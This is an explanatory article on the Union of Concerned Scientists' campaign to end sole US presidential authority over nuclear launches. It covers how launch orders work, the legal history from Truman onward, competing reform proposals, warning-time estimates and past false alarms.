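# The Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign against sole presidential authority to launch nuclear weapons

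## How a US nuclear launch is ordered, and who wants to change it

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The president does not have to consult anyone first, and no adviser, general or member of Congress can veto the order. This arrangement, called sole authority, dates from the first years after the Second World War, and every president since Harry Truman has kept it in some form. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American science advocacy group, has argued since about 2016 for ending sole authority and requiring two other officials to agree to a launch order.

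### From the briefcase to the launch crews

A launch can begin in two ways. In Senate testimony in 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the first, sensors have indicated incoming missiles, while in the second, nothing is in the air and the president raises the subject of a launch. In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle follows both routes and finds that the steps are much the same but the time available differs.

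When there is an attack, infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost at once. The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center (the command center) at the Pentagon. Radars can confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch. If the warning teams are confident enough, officers open an emergency conference and bring in more and more senior people, ending with the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate warning and communication systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the usual estimate is that the president would have fewer than ten of those minutes to decide.

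A military officer follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase weighing 40 pounds or a little more. It holds secure communications equipment and the "black book", a menu of attack options that planners have prepared and military lawyers have reviewed. The book used to be a thick set of war plans, but planners shortened it after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry. One of Bill Clinton's military aides compared the shorter version to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also do nothing and wait, or ask Strategic Command for a new option, but in a crisis the command's planners could build only a small strike quickly, and lawyers would still have to review it.

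Once the talk turns to strike options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference, which a senior officer at the command center manages. The president states a choice and then gives an identification code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which some presidents have carried in a pocket and others have left in the briefcase. The codes change daily. They only prove identity and do not set off the weapons, though people often call them "the nuclear codes". UCS explained in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) that the military needs some way to tell the president from, say, a Russian hacker. The check does not assess the merits of the order. Accounts differ on who checks the code. Brookings (2020) says the defense secretary or another official does, and Knight-Boyle says the command center does.

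The command center then turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

Crews receive the message within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message to confirm that the order is genuine. Land-based missile crews then enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. UCS put the delay between message and launch at 60 seconds for these missiles and 12 minutes for submarines; Knight-Boyle's figures are two minutes and about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

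### Who could lawfully refuse

Neither the military nor Congress can overrule a president's order to launch nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires officers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. A nuclear strike is lawful only if it meets the tests of the law of armed conflict: military necessity, distinction between military targets and civilians, and civilian harm proportionate to the military aim. UCS wrote in 2017 that after the president has given the right codes, "no one has the authority to stop the launch process." That is accurate if it means that nobody may block an order for being unwise, but it omits the duty to disobey an unlawful order.

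So who might refuse a launch order depends on who knows enough to judge it. The president's advisers know a good deal but have no formal part in the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

The officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command are best placed to refuse a launch order. They see the warning data, so they would know if an order had come without any sign of an attack. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that in such a case he would first ask for more information and bring other officials into the conversation. He thought it implausible, though theoretically possible, that officers there would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts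 to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal.

Refusal lower in the chain of command has little effect. A crew in an underground bunker doesn't know why the order was given and must presume it lawful. The system is also designed to work even if some crews refuse. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so four of the five would have to refuse to prevent it.

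Even at the top, the legal check is narrow, and it gets narrower in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that, for example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if the planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver was not much worried about a president who went mad on a quiet day, but he said there was little protection against one who behaved erratically during a war. An officer who refused a launch order and turned out to be wrong about the law would face up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and possibly death in wartime.

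Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on the president's power to order a launch. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if Trump ordered one. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to stop an order, and officers had no duty to follow their instructions.

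### Truman, NSC-30 and the law

Sole presidential authority began as a way to restrain the military. Truman allowed the bombing of Hiroshima but did not order it. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the directive of July 25, 1945, which provided for dropping more bombs on the listed cities as the bombs became ready. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference."

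This changed on August 10, the day after Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the chief of staff, wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." Japan's offer to surrender that morning was probably part of the reason. Truman also told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace.

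Over the next three years Truman kept the weapons themselves away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of them to a civilian commission. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of military custody during the 1948 Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off.

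Most accounts treat the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30, as the founding document. It came that September. Paragraph 13 leaves the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required," but doesn't address whether the president must consult anyone or whether anyone else may object. Most of the paper argues for settling nothing in advance. NSC-30 warns that open debate would make the Soviets doubt American resolve, and it advises against deciding beforehand whether, or in what circumstances, the United States would use the bomb. Nearly four years later, the Council's staff was still trying to outline how a president should get advice on the question, as a study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's series of historical documents, shows.

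As Soviet forces grew, the main reason for the policy shifted from restraint to speed, and for a time the policy itself changed. In 1959 Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Lyndon Johnson cut these powers back in 1968, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992. Presidents delegated this authority and withdrew it without asking Congress, which is good evidence that its exact terms are a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) restated the current policy that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment."

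No statute explicitly grants that authority. The closest is a clause of the 1946 Act, still in force in amended form, that lets the president order the transfer of weapons to the military "for such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country. Truman's officials relied on it heavily. A 1951 State Department paper asserted that the power to decide on atomic weapons rested with the president "by statute." Yet the clause concerns the transfer of weapons out of civilian hands, and Knight-Boyle points out that it did not require the president to approve each use. In *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a legal memorandum for Congress, Mulligan (2017) says only that one could argue that the clause grants this power. If the power does come from that clause, Congress can amend the clause.

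Most defenders of sole authority therefore rely on the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. But it also gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and to make rules for the armed forces, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Where these powers overlap, courts use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case about Truman's seizure of steel mills. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. In the last case, the president can prevail only if the Constitution gives Congress no power over the matter.

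No court has decided whether the use of nuclear weapons is such a matter. One side argues that choosing a weapon is a battlefield decision, so Congress cannot forbid a particular weapon, just as it cannot order a unit from one hill to another. The other side argues that because Congress can decide whether to create the forces, it can also set terms for their use. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down a statute for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations. That slightly supports the second side, although courts have usually avoided ruling on such disputes. The president's claim is strongest when the country is under attack, so a law that covered only first strikes would be easier to defend than the UCS plan, which also covers retaliation.

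In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill (2021) argues that Congress should write rules for the decision process, as it has for covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. Rudesill wants rules that a president cannot waive, unlike those the executive branch has set for itself.

### UCS and the rival proposals

Launch on warning, which the US government calls "launch under attack", means launching missiles after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before any warhead has exploded. The option exists largely because of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in fixed silos at known locations. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a president may instead "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon keeps launch under attack as a capability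 but denies that a credible response depends on it.

High alert, which UCS usually calls "hair-trigger alert," means keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. The ICBMs and some of the submarines at sea are on alert every day, while the bombers would need longer. UCS counted roughly 900 weapons ready for immediate launch in 2017; Rudesill, using 2019 estimates, put the figure above 1,000.

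First use means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has. A no-first-use policy or law would rule that out in all circumstances, but the United States has never adopted one. A president who launched on a false alarm would be using nuclear weapons first without intending to, which is one reason the arguments over launching on warning and over first use tend to overlap.

Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded UCS, a nonprofit that also works on climate and energy, in 1969. Its Global Security Program works on nuclear weapons through technical analysis and advocacy. The program's objection to the launch system starts with submarines, which carry most of the deployed US weapons and would survive an attack on the silos. UCS therefore argues that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch from land.

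Defenders of the present system would keep a single decider, because a second person might be dead, out of reach or opposed when the country had to respond. UCS would let an order take effect only if the next two people in the line of succession agreed. These are normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, both elected officials. Political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that a first-use order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would allow first use only if Congress authorized it. UCS is also among those who would ban first use outright.

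## The UCS proposal that two other officials must agree

UCS starts from three premises: any president may turn out to be unfit or reckless, nobody can call back a launched missile, and there are workable ways to share the decision. Its shortest statement of them is a December 2019 fact sheet, *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority*.

### Nixon, Schlesinger and the unfit president

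UCS does not base the first premise on any one president. Days before Donald Trump's first inauguration, David Wright, then co-director of its Global Security Program, argued in *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that the system had to change "no matter who is sitting in the Oval Office." Some presidents have governed while impaired. Jonas and McWhorter mention John Kennedy's painkillers and Richard Nixon's drinking in *Nuclear Launch Authority* (2021), and Knight-Boyle adds that Ronald Reagan was diagnosed with Alzheimer's five years after leaving office.

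In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) questions the usual picture of a "crazy president" because mental illness is often subtle and methodical, and a sane president can also respond terribly to a crisis or listen to bellicose advisers. This makes an unjustified launch order more plausible, but it also means that a second official might not notice anything wrong.

UCS cites events in 1974 as evidence that the danger is real. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, recall that Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal and that many advisers thought him unstable. They write that during the impeachment hearings Nixon told reporters he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. They also cite Schlesinger's reported instruction to the military about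 "any emergency order coming from the President".

Some of this is uncertain. In *The Finger on the Button* (2019), Lewis and Tertrais date Nixon's remark to November 1973 and say he made it to a group of congressmen. UCS left the remark out of its 2019 fact sheet but kept Schlesinger's instruction, citing a 2014 New York Times obituary. Knight-Boyle cites the same obituary, so the two accounts are not independent.

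The evidence for the instruction comes mostly from Schlesinger. The Washington Post reported on August 22, 1974, two weeks after Nixon resigned, that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched for orders outside the normal chain of command. Stephens, in *Who's Schlesinger now?*, notes a suspicion that Schlesinger leaked the story, and also quotes an unnamed member of the Joint Chiefs who remembered the group's shock at the instruction. Blaine Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying that in July he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order had to come to him directly.

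History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* flatly rejects Schlesinger's story. It reports finding no document or public official to support him, only routine messages to commanders from the days in August when Nixon handed over to Gerald Ford. But those messages can't settle what Schlesinger said to Brown in July. Nixon called the story "incredible". Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, reports that most historians believe it and asks who would have written such a thing down.

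Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind to Brown. It is less certain that he had nuclear weapons in mind, because the Post wrote about orders to military units, and the phrase "such as a nuclear launch order" is UCS's interpretation of the quotation. UCS's main point doesn't depend on the answer, because Schlesinger's instruction was at best an informal barrier, and if the story is false, even that barrier didn't exist.

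Nobody disputes the second premise, that missiles cannot be recalled, but it is true only of missiles as engineers have built them so far. In a 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn suggested that Congress ask for reports on ways to abort an accidental launch. An abort system would do little to stop a president who intended to launch.

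### What other nuclear states do

UCS cites other countries as evidence that the launch decision can be shared. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (MacDonald, 2017) compared the nine nuclear-armed states, and UCS summarized the results in a press release on November 14, 2017, *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority*. The release listed France and North Korea alongside the United States as countries where one leader decides. Wellerstein examined the same subject two years later and often reached different conclusions.

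| Country | UCS | Wellerstein |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Probably the president, defense minister and chief of the general staff together | At least two of the same three; unclear whether the president must be one of them |
| China | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair alone | The heads of two committees, but one person currently heads both |
| India | A council, with the final call reportedly the prime minister's | The prime minister |
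| Pakistan | A council, by consensus or else by majority | The prime minister |
| Israel | No single person or organization | Possibly the prime minister and the defense minister, or another minister if one person holds both posts |
| Britain | The prime minister, but defense officials could appeal to the monarch, and Parliament could force a resignation | The prime minister, with no discretion for the military |
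| France | The president alone | By one account, the president and a senior military aide, who each hold half the codes |
| North Korea | The leader alone | Nothing authoritative |

UCS concluded that there are "viable alternatives" to the American system. Its web page comparing the systems, *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), makes a more cautious claim about France, where two military chiefs may also have a role. Secrecy makes all these descriptions uncertain, and they show little about how any of the arrangements would work under attack.

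Russia is the most useful comparison because it also keeps missiles ready for prompt launch and so faces much the same time pressure. If it really does require two or three people to authorize a launch, such a force can be run without a single decider. But the Russian president's two colleagues are subordinates. In War on the Rocks, Lewis and Tertrais observe that many countries give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff. No country in the table gives a veto to the leader of a legislature, so foreign practice supports adding a second person more than it supports adding the Speaker of the House.

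### How the plan would work

UCS staff suggested other groups before the organization settled on the Speaker and the vice president. In January 2017 Wright suggested a group of five: the president, the vice president, the Speaker and the secretaries of state and defense. That November Lisbeth Gronlund, the program's other co-director, gave a similar list that also included the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is third in the line of succession. Neither said whether everyone in the group would have to agree.

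By January 2018, Gronlund and colleagues had a more definite plan. The president would choose an attack option, presumably after talking to advisers, and give the order to the command center, as now. The command center would send it to the launch crews only if the next two people in the line of succession also agreed. Those two would vote yes or no on the president's choice, so that three people would not have to negotiate an attack plan. The rule would cover retaliation as well as first use.

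To find the two officials, the command center would rely on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which already tracks everyone in the line of succession and their status, so that the command center knows who is president if several leaders die at once. The vice president has a separate nuclear briefcase, and another goes with the "designated survivor", the official who stays away from events such as the State of the Union address. Gronlund and colleagues argue that if the government trusts this system to pass on launch authority after a president's death, it should also trust the system to reach two more people for a vote. This is a good argument about finding and connecting people, but it is less convincing about the decision itself, because a successor who inherits launch authority decides alone.

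Gronlund and colleagues foresaw that there might not be time to reach everyone during a massive surprise attack by Russia or a US launch on warning. If the command center could reach only one other official, that person and the president could authorize the launch, and if it could reach nobody, the president could act alone. In a period of high tension, the United States would secure communications with these officials in advance, so the fallback should matter mainly in an unexpected attack. William Perry, a former defense secretary who saw the paper before publication, called the process "much better than the present process" in UCS's *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (2018).

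The 2018 paper proposed that the two officials judge whether an order was valid, meaning that the president was mentally fit to give it, and lawful, meaning that the attack complied with the law of armed conflict. Gronlund and colleagues doubted that anyone at the command center had the job of checking whether an order was lawful. In the 2019 fact sheet, UCS also proposed letting either official veto a launch that seemed unwise.

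This change is bigger than it looks, because an official who stops an unwise order is sharing the president's decision rather than enforcing a limit that already exists. Gronlund and Wright gave the reasoning in *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use — but Need More* in 2021, after they had left UCS. By then they thought that military leaders would hold up an unexpected order until they had determined that it was legal. Their remaining worry was a legal but unwise attack, which only the president could prevent. The third ground may not have changed much in practice, since nothing in the 2018 version would have stopped an official from voting no for other reasons.

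UCS gives three reasons for choosing these two officials. They have political legitimacy, because they are already next in line by law to become commander in chief. They are elected, and one of them leads the House, so the public would have some voice in the decision, though less than if Congress had to vote. The president also cannot fire them.

### Certification and consultation

UCS objects to cabinet certification mainly because the president can fire cabinet members. *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) addresses two opposite problems. The military might comply with a first-strike order that the president had not thought through, or officers might refuse a president's order because they doubted that it was genuine or objected to it on moral grounds. Betts and Waxman think a refusal might prevent a disaster but would badly damage civilian control.

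The defense secretary would certify that a first-use order was "valid," meaning only that it was "definitely from the commander in chief," not that the president was fit to give it. The attorney general would certify that the order was legal. Together, the two certifications would also guard against false orders from hackers or a rogue military aide. Betts and Waxman see no danger of slowing retaliation, because the requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack."

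They expected the objection that this would interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief, and they answered that the step is necessary to make sure the military carries out the president's commands properly. A law would also give officers firm legal ground for resisting an order to start a nuclear war without good reason. Because the attorney general would judge each order, Congress would not have to decide in advance when a president may use nuclear weapons without its approval.

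Gronlund and colleagues reply that a president could fire an official who refused to certify an order, and then fire the replacements until one agreed. This is a serious weakness against a determined president, although each dismissal would take time and alert more people. Knight-Boyle worries that officials might argue over whether "conditions of enemy attack" existed just when they needed to act. Jonas and McWhorter object to choosing the attorney general, who has no day-to-day role in military affairs. Wellerstein considers legality the wrong test because the United States has drawn up elaborate nuclear war plans that it considers compatible with the law of armed conflict.

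Jonas and McWhorter would require the vice president and the defense secretary to agree to first use, and would leave retaliation to the president alone. The defense secretary would have to get legal advice and share it with the other two. This looks like a sensible compromise between UCS and Betts and Waxman, because it includes the vice president, whom the president can't fire, and keeps the decision inside the executive branch. However, it adds no check against retaliating over a false alarm, which under the UCS plan would at least require two other officials to agree.

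The political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, opposes adding any required approver. Whitlark argues that another approval would weaken adversaries' belief that the weapons will always work when the president needs them, and deterrence depends on that belief. Military lawyers and commanders already take part in planning and execution. Whitlark proposes that defense and legal officials discuss possible scenarios with congressional leaders in peacetime.

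The Nuclear Threat Initiative paper also emphasizes advice over vetoes. Moniz and Nunn want a full legal and policy review of every attack option before it goes into the plans. When time allows, the president would consult the secretaries of defense and state, the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command. The president would also consult at least the four party leaders in the House and Senate, and a permanent council of congressional leaders would make such conversations routine. Moniz and Nunn warn that requiring Congress to authorize every use could weaken deterrence, but they would let Congress require its authorization for first use, except when an attack is imminent or under way.

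In their 2021 *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*, Moniz and Nunn noted that a president could issue guidance on consultation without calling either branch's powers into question. This is the main advantage of consultation over a veto, but the president may ignore the advice. Jonas and McWhorter add that such conversations would probably happen anyway, and that it is unclear what would count as consulting someone.

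The idea still has support. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, returned to it in the Miami Herald's *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (June 2026). They want the president to consult a small team of cabinet and congressional leaders when possible. They also want a law requiring the president to at least consult congressional leaders before first use, so that a president can't rely only on "yes" men and women.

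### Unreachable officials, reluctant officials and the Speaker's veto

Under the fallback rule in the UCS plan, an official is out of reach if the command center can't communicate with them "in a timely manner", but Gronlund and colleagues set no time limit. A military officer on duty would probably have to decide when to stop trying, and therefore whether a civilian's veto still counted. A president in a hurry might press that officer to give up early. It is also unclear whether the command center would try the next person on the list if the Speaker didn't answer. The 2018 paper refers to "two people on the succession list", while the 2019 fact sheet refers to "two designated officials".

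Firmer rules could fix much of this. Wellerstein suggests that a shared system could revert to a single decider under conditions set in advance, which would also give an enemy less reason to kill one of the officials to disable it. Jonas and McWhorter would have the deputy defense secretary and the secretary of state decide if the vice president and defense secretary were dead, injured or out of reach, though the president can fire both substitutes.

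Knight-Boyle objects that a disagreement could leave the United States unable to respond to an attack. The UCS fallback doesn't help if an official answers the phone and says no, because it covers only people the command center can't reach. In an invented example of the tradeoff, each of the three people would approve a justified retaliation nine times in ten and an unjustified strike one time in ten. If they decided independently, all three would approve the justified retaliation 73 percent of the time and the unjustified strike once in a thousand times. The real effects would be smaller in both directions, because the three would hear much the same briefing and influence one another. Wellerstein warns that small groups are prone to groupthink and that people in large groups may stop feeling responsible.

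The Speaker's value as a check would also depend on which party controls the House. Jonas and McWhorter fear that a Speaker from the opposing party would bring political bargaining into a decision about national survival, and they ask whether anyone could imagine Trump seeking Nancy Pelosi's approval for a first strike. But such a Speaker would also be the most independent of the president. When the president's party controls the House, both officials are the president's political allies, and one was the president's running mate. The president could not fire them, but they would have strong reasons to go along, so UCS's case for their independence is only partly convincing.

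A more basic objection is constitutional. Jonas and McWhorter argue that only the executive may choose how to fight, so giving the Speaker a veto would violate the separation of powers. Knight-Boyle also doubts that a veto by any second official would survive a constitutional challenge.

UCS's point about the line of succession is a weak reply. The Speaker would gain the president's powers only if the president and vice president were gone, whereas the plan would give some of those powers to a sitting legislator. Gronlund and colleagues' comparison with the 25th Amendment has a similar problem. The amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet remove an unfit president from power, but under the plan the Speaker alone could block an order on grounds of unfitness.

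Wellerstein offers a better defense of shared authority in general. He considers the constitutional arguments for a single decider flimsy and thinks people developed them to justify an existing practice. Civilian control of the military does not require a single civilian, and relying on generals to refuse a bad order arguably undermines that control. If someone should be able to stop a launch, he asks, "why not formalize it?" His argument is a good reason to give a second civilian a formal say, but it does not show that the civilian may be a member of Congress.

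Much also depends on who adopts the plan. In a footnote to the 2019 fact sheet, UCS wrote that Congress can endorse such a change but only the administration can make it. Gronlund and Wright accordingly urged Joe Biden in 2021 to limit his own authority, but the Pentagon restated sole authority in 2024. A president could also undo a rule that a president made, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, so the rule would be least reliable with the kind of reckless president UCS has in mind. A statute would be harder for a president to set aside, but Congress would then be giving its own Speaker a veto over the commander in chief, which is where the constitutional objection is strongest.

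## Whether short warning time requires a single decider

The practical argument for sole authority is that, with Russian missiles half an hour away, a president who had to find two other officials and get their votes might lose the chance to launch the silo-based missiles. Officials usually pair this argument with the older one about civilian control. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from 2025, gives both reasons. Correll, the nominee to run Strategic Command, answered only "Yes" when the committee asked whether the president should be the sole authority.

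### The case for speed and one voice

A disarming strike against missile silos looks too risky to an enemy if the missiles might be launched before its warheads arrive. Launching that quickly requires someone who can give a valid order within minutes, and crews who have no doubt whose order counts. A single president with successors already designated meets both conditions, while a group of three people who must agree might not.

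Even Bruce Blair, a leading critic of the system, accepted much of this. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a co-founder of Global Zero, a movement for nuclear disarmament. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) credited the launch procedure with leaving the decision to the highest civilian official and allowing a fast response.

Correll also opposed lowering the alert level of the ICBMs. Correll wrote that they are the most responsive and most widely dispersed part of the force, and that nobody could hope to destroy them without a full-scale attack on the American homeland. Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian for nuclear deterrence, made the same case to a House subcommittee in April 2026. *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* says the ICBMs present attackers with "an impossibly high bar". Correll also warned that a no-first-use policy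 might lead some allies to build their own weapons, and some analysts fear that taking missiles off alert would also weaken allies' confidence.

Some of these benefits don't depend on speed. An attacker would have to aim at hundreds of silos whether or not the missiles inside were ready to launch. Kadlec also called the ICBM "highly survivable," which is hard to reconcile with a need to fire it before it is destroyed. UCS replies that allies worry about whether the United States would retaliate on their behalf, and that a few minutes either way makes no difference to that. As Dumbacher notes, the official view since at least 2022 has been that a president need not rely on launching under attack. The remaining, narrower claim that a quick-launch option adds to an attacker's doubts is probably true, but UCS argues that the added doubt isn't worth the risk of a mistaken launch.

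### Where the thirty minutes go

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, released in February 2016, contains a timeline for an attack by land-based missiles from Russia. The first four rows below come from that timeline. The fifth uses Blair's estimate for sending the order, and the last combines his estimate with the UCS figure.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes elapsed, at most |
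|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | Up to 3 | 3 |
| Warning staff assess the data and report upward | 3 to 4 | 7 |
| Commanders brief the president | Up to 1 | 8 |
| The president decides | Up to 12 | 20 |
| The command center prepares and sends the order | About 2 | 22 |
| ICBM crews launch | 1 to 2 | 24 |

UCS does not itemize the remaining six minutes or so of the thirty. Senior officers have to confer before they brief the president, and someone has to get the president onto a secure line. The missiles also have to clear their silos before the first warheads land.

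The 12-minute figure came from Global Zero. UCS cites a 2015 report by the group, and *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, quotes "at most twelve minutes" from a 2012 one. The UCS and Global Zero timelines are therefore one estimate.

UCS has given smaller numbers elsewhere. In January 2017, Wright wrote "about 10 minutes" in *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, while *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, published the same day, gave "fewer than 10". The 2018 paper by Gronlund and colleagues gave "less than 10". These figures are consistent with the 2016 timeline, because its 12 minutes was a maximum and UCS said then that the real figure was likely to be much lower. A president who waited for radar to confirm the satellite data, about ten minutes after launch, would already have used two of the 12 minutes. The usual estimate also allows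 time for mechanical and administrative steps, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Other estimates are shorter. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last 30 seconds and the president might have six minutes or less. Jeffrey Lewis, who directs a nonproliferation program at the James Martin Center, drew up a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh options. Lewis also co-wrote the brief that quotes the 12-minute figure, so the two numbers probably measure different things. Twelve minutes appears to be the longest possible time between the briefing and the last moment an order would be useful, and two or three minutes appears to be the time left to think.

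A missile launched from a submarine near the US coast could arrive sooner, in 15 minutes by Blair's estimate. The steps in the table other than the president's decision take up to 12 minutes in total, which would leave about three minutes for that decision. Such an attack might also be aimed at Washington. Brown and Lewis write that as arsenals grew, planners came to worry less about a strike on all the weapons than about one that killed the country's leaders.

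Strategic Command has tried to gain time by starting the emergency procedure earlier. According to Blair, it may now begin before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has left the ground. The president gets more time to decide but has less information.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a working computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. After six minutes, officials learned that the radar sites had detected nothing, so they decided that no immediate action was needed.

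On June 3, 1980, a failed computer chip caused another false warning of a large attack. Bomber crews started their engines before the alert ended, and the chip caused at least one more false alarm before anyone found the fault. Blair describes a night-time call telling Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that 220 missiles were incoming, and then a second call that raised the number to 2,200. Blair dates the calls to 1979, but he blames a defective chip, which fits the 1980 alarm.

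The Soviet case of September 26, 1983, was more worrying. An early warning satellite signaled the launch of five American missiles and seemed to be working properly, so the officer in charge should have reported an attack. Instead, he told his commanders that it was a false alarm, though he did not yet know that. He relied partly on instinct and partly on the belief that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the error.

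On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and a computer identified it as a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert. Brown and Lewis write that aides brought the nuclear command suitcase to President Boris Yeltsin. Russian satellites showed no further launches, and the country's leaders declared a false alarm.

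UCS gives the length of the confusion only for 1979. It reports that warning staff in two unnamed American false alarms needed eight minutes to sort through the data and were relieved of duty as a result. The timeline allows them three or four minutes, so any extra time they took would leave the president less time to decide.

UCS concedes that most such incidents posed no serious risk, because only one or two things went wrong and a mistaken launch would require several. Blair adds that none of the American alarms during the Cold War reached the president. In 1979 the second set of sensors worked as intended, which supports the defenders' case. But both 1979 and 1995 were fairly calm years, and in 1983, when US-Soviet relations were terrible, a great deal depended on one officer's judgment. Blair also reports that presidents have received several warnings of ambiguous threats since roughly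 2008, as more countries have tested more missiles.

### Submarines, silos and the re-alerting race

UCS concludes that the United States should take its ICBMs off high alert and remove launch on warning from its war plans. The president would have to wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion on American or allied territory before launching, a condition UCS repeated in its 2019 fact sheet. The United States might lose the missiles in its silos by waiting, but waiting would not cause more deaths among the people under the incoming warheads, since a launch on warning doesn't stop those warheads.

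UCS thinks the country can withstand the loss of its ICBMs because it has submarines, whose missiles are at least about as accurate. A partly declassified 2012 Pentagon study found that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage, mainly because the submarines would survive. In a 2017 reply to a reader, Wright said that eight to ten submarines were at sea, each with about 100 warheads. He added that the United States would no longer need to hit silos Russia had already emptied.

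The numbers have changed little since. In their running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has 1,670 strategic warheads deployed as of early 2026. An earlier breakdown by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues gives the same total, with 400 on ICBMs, about 970 on submarine missiles and 300 at bomber bases. Submarines thus carry nearly 60 percent of these warheads, though some submarines are always in port. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them American or Russian.

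UCS also argues that alert status cannot matter to deterrence, because a rational Russia would fear the submarines anyway and an irrational one would not be deterred by the ICBMs either. This is too simple, since a leader in a crisis might be rational and still misjudge the odds, or might bet on killing everyone who could give the submarines an order.

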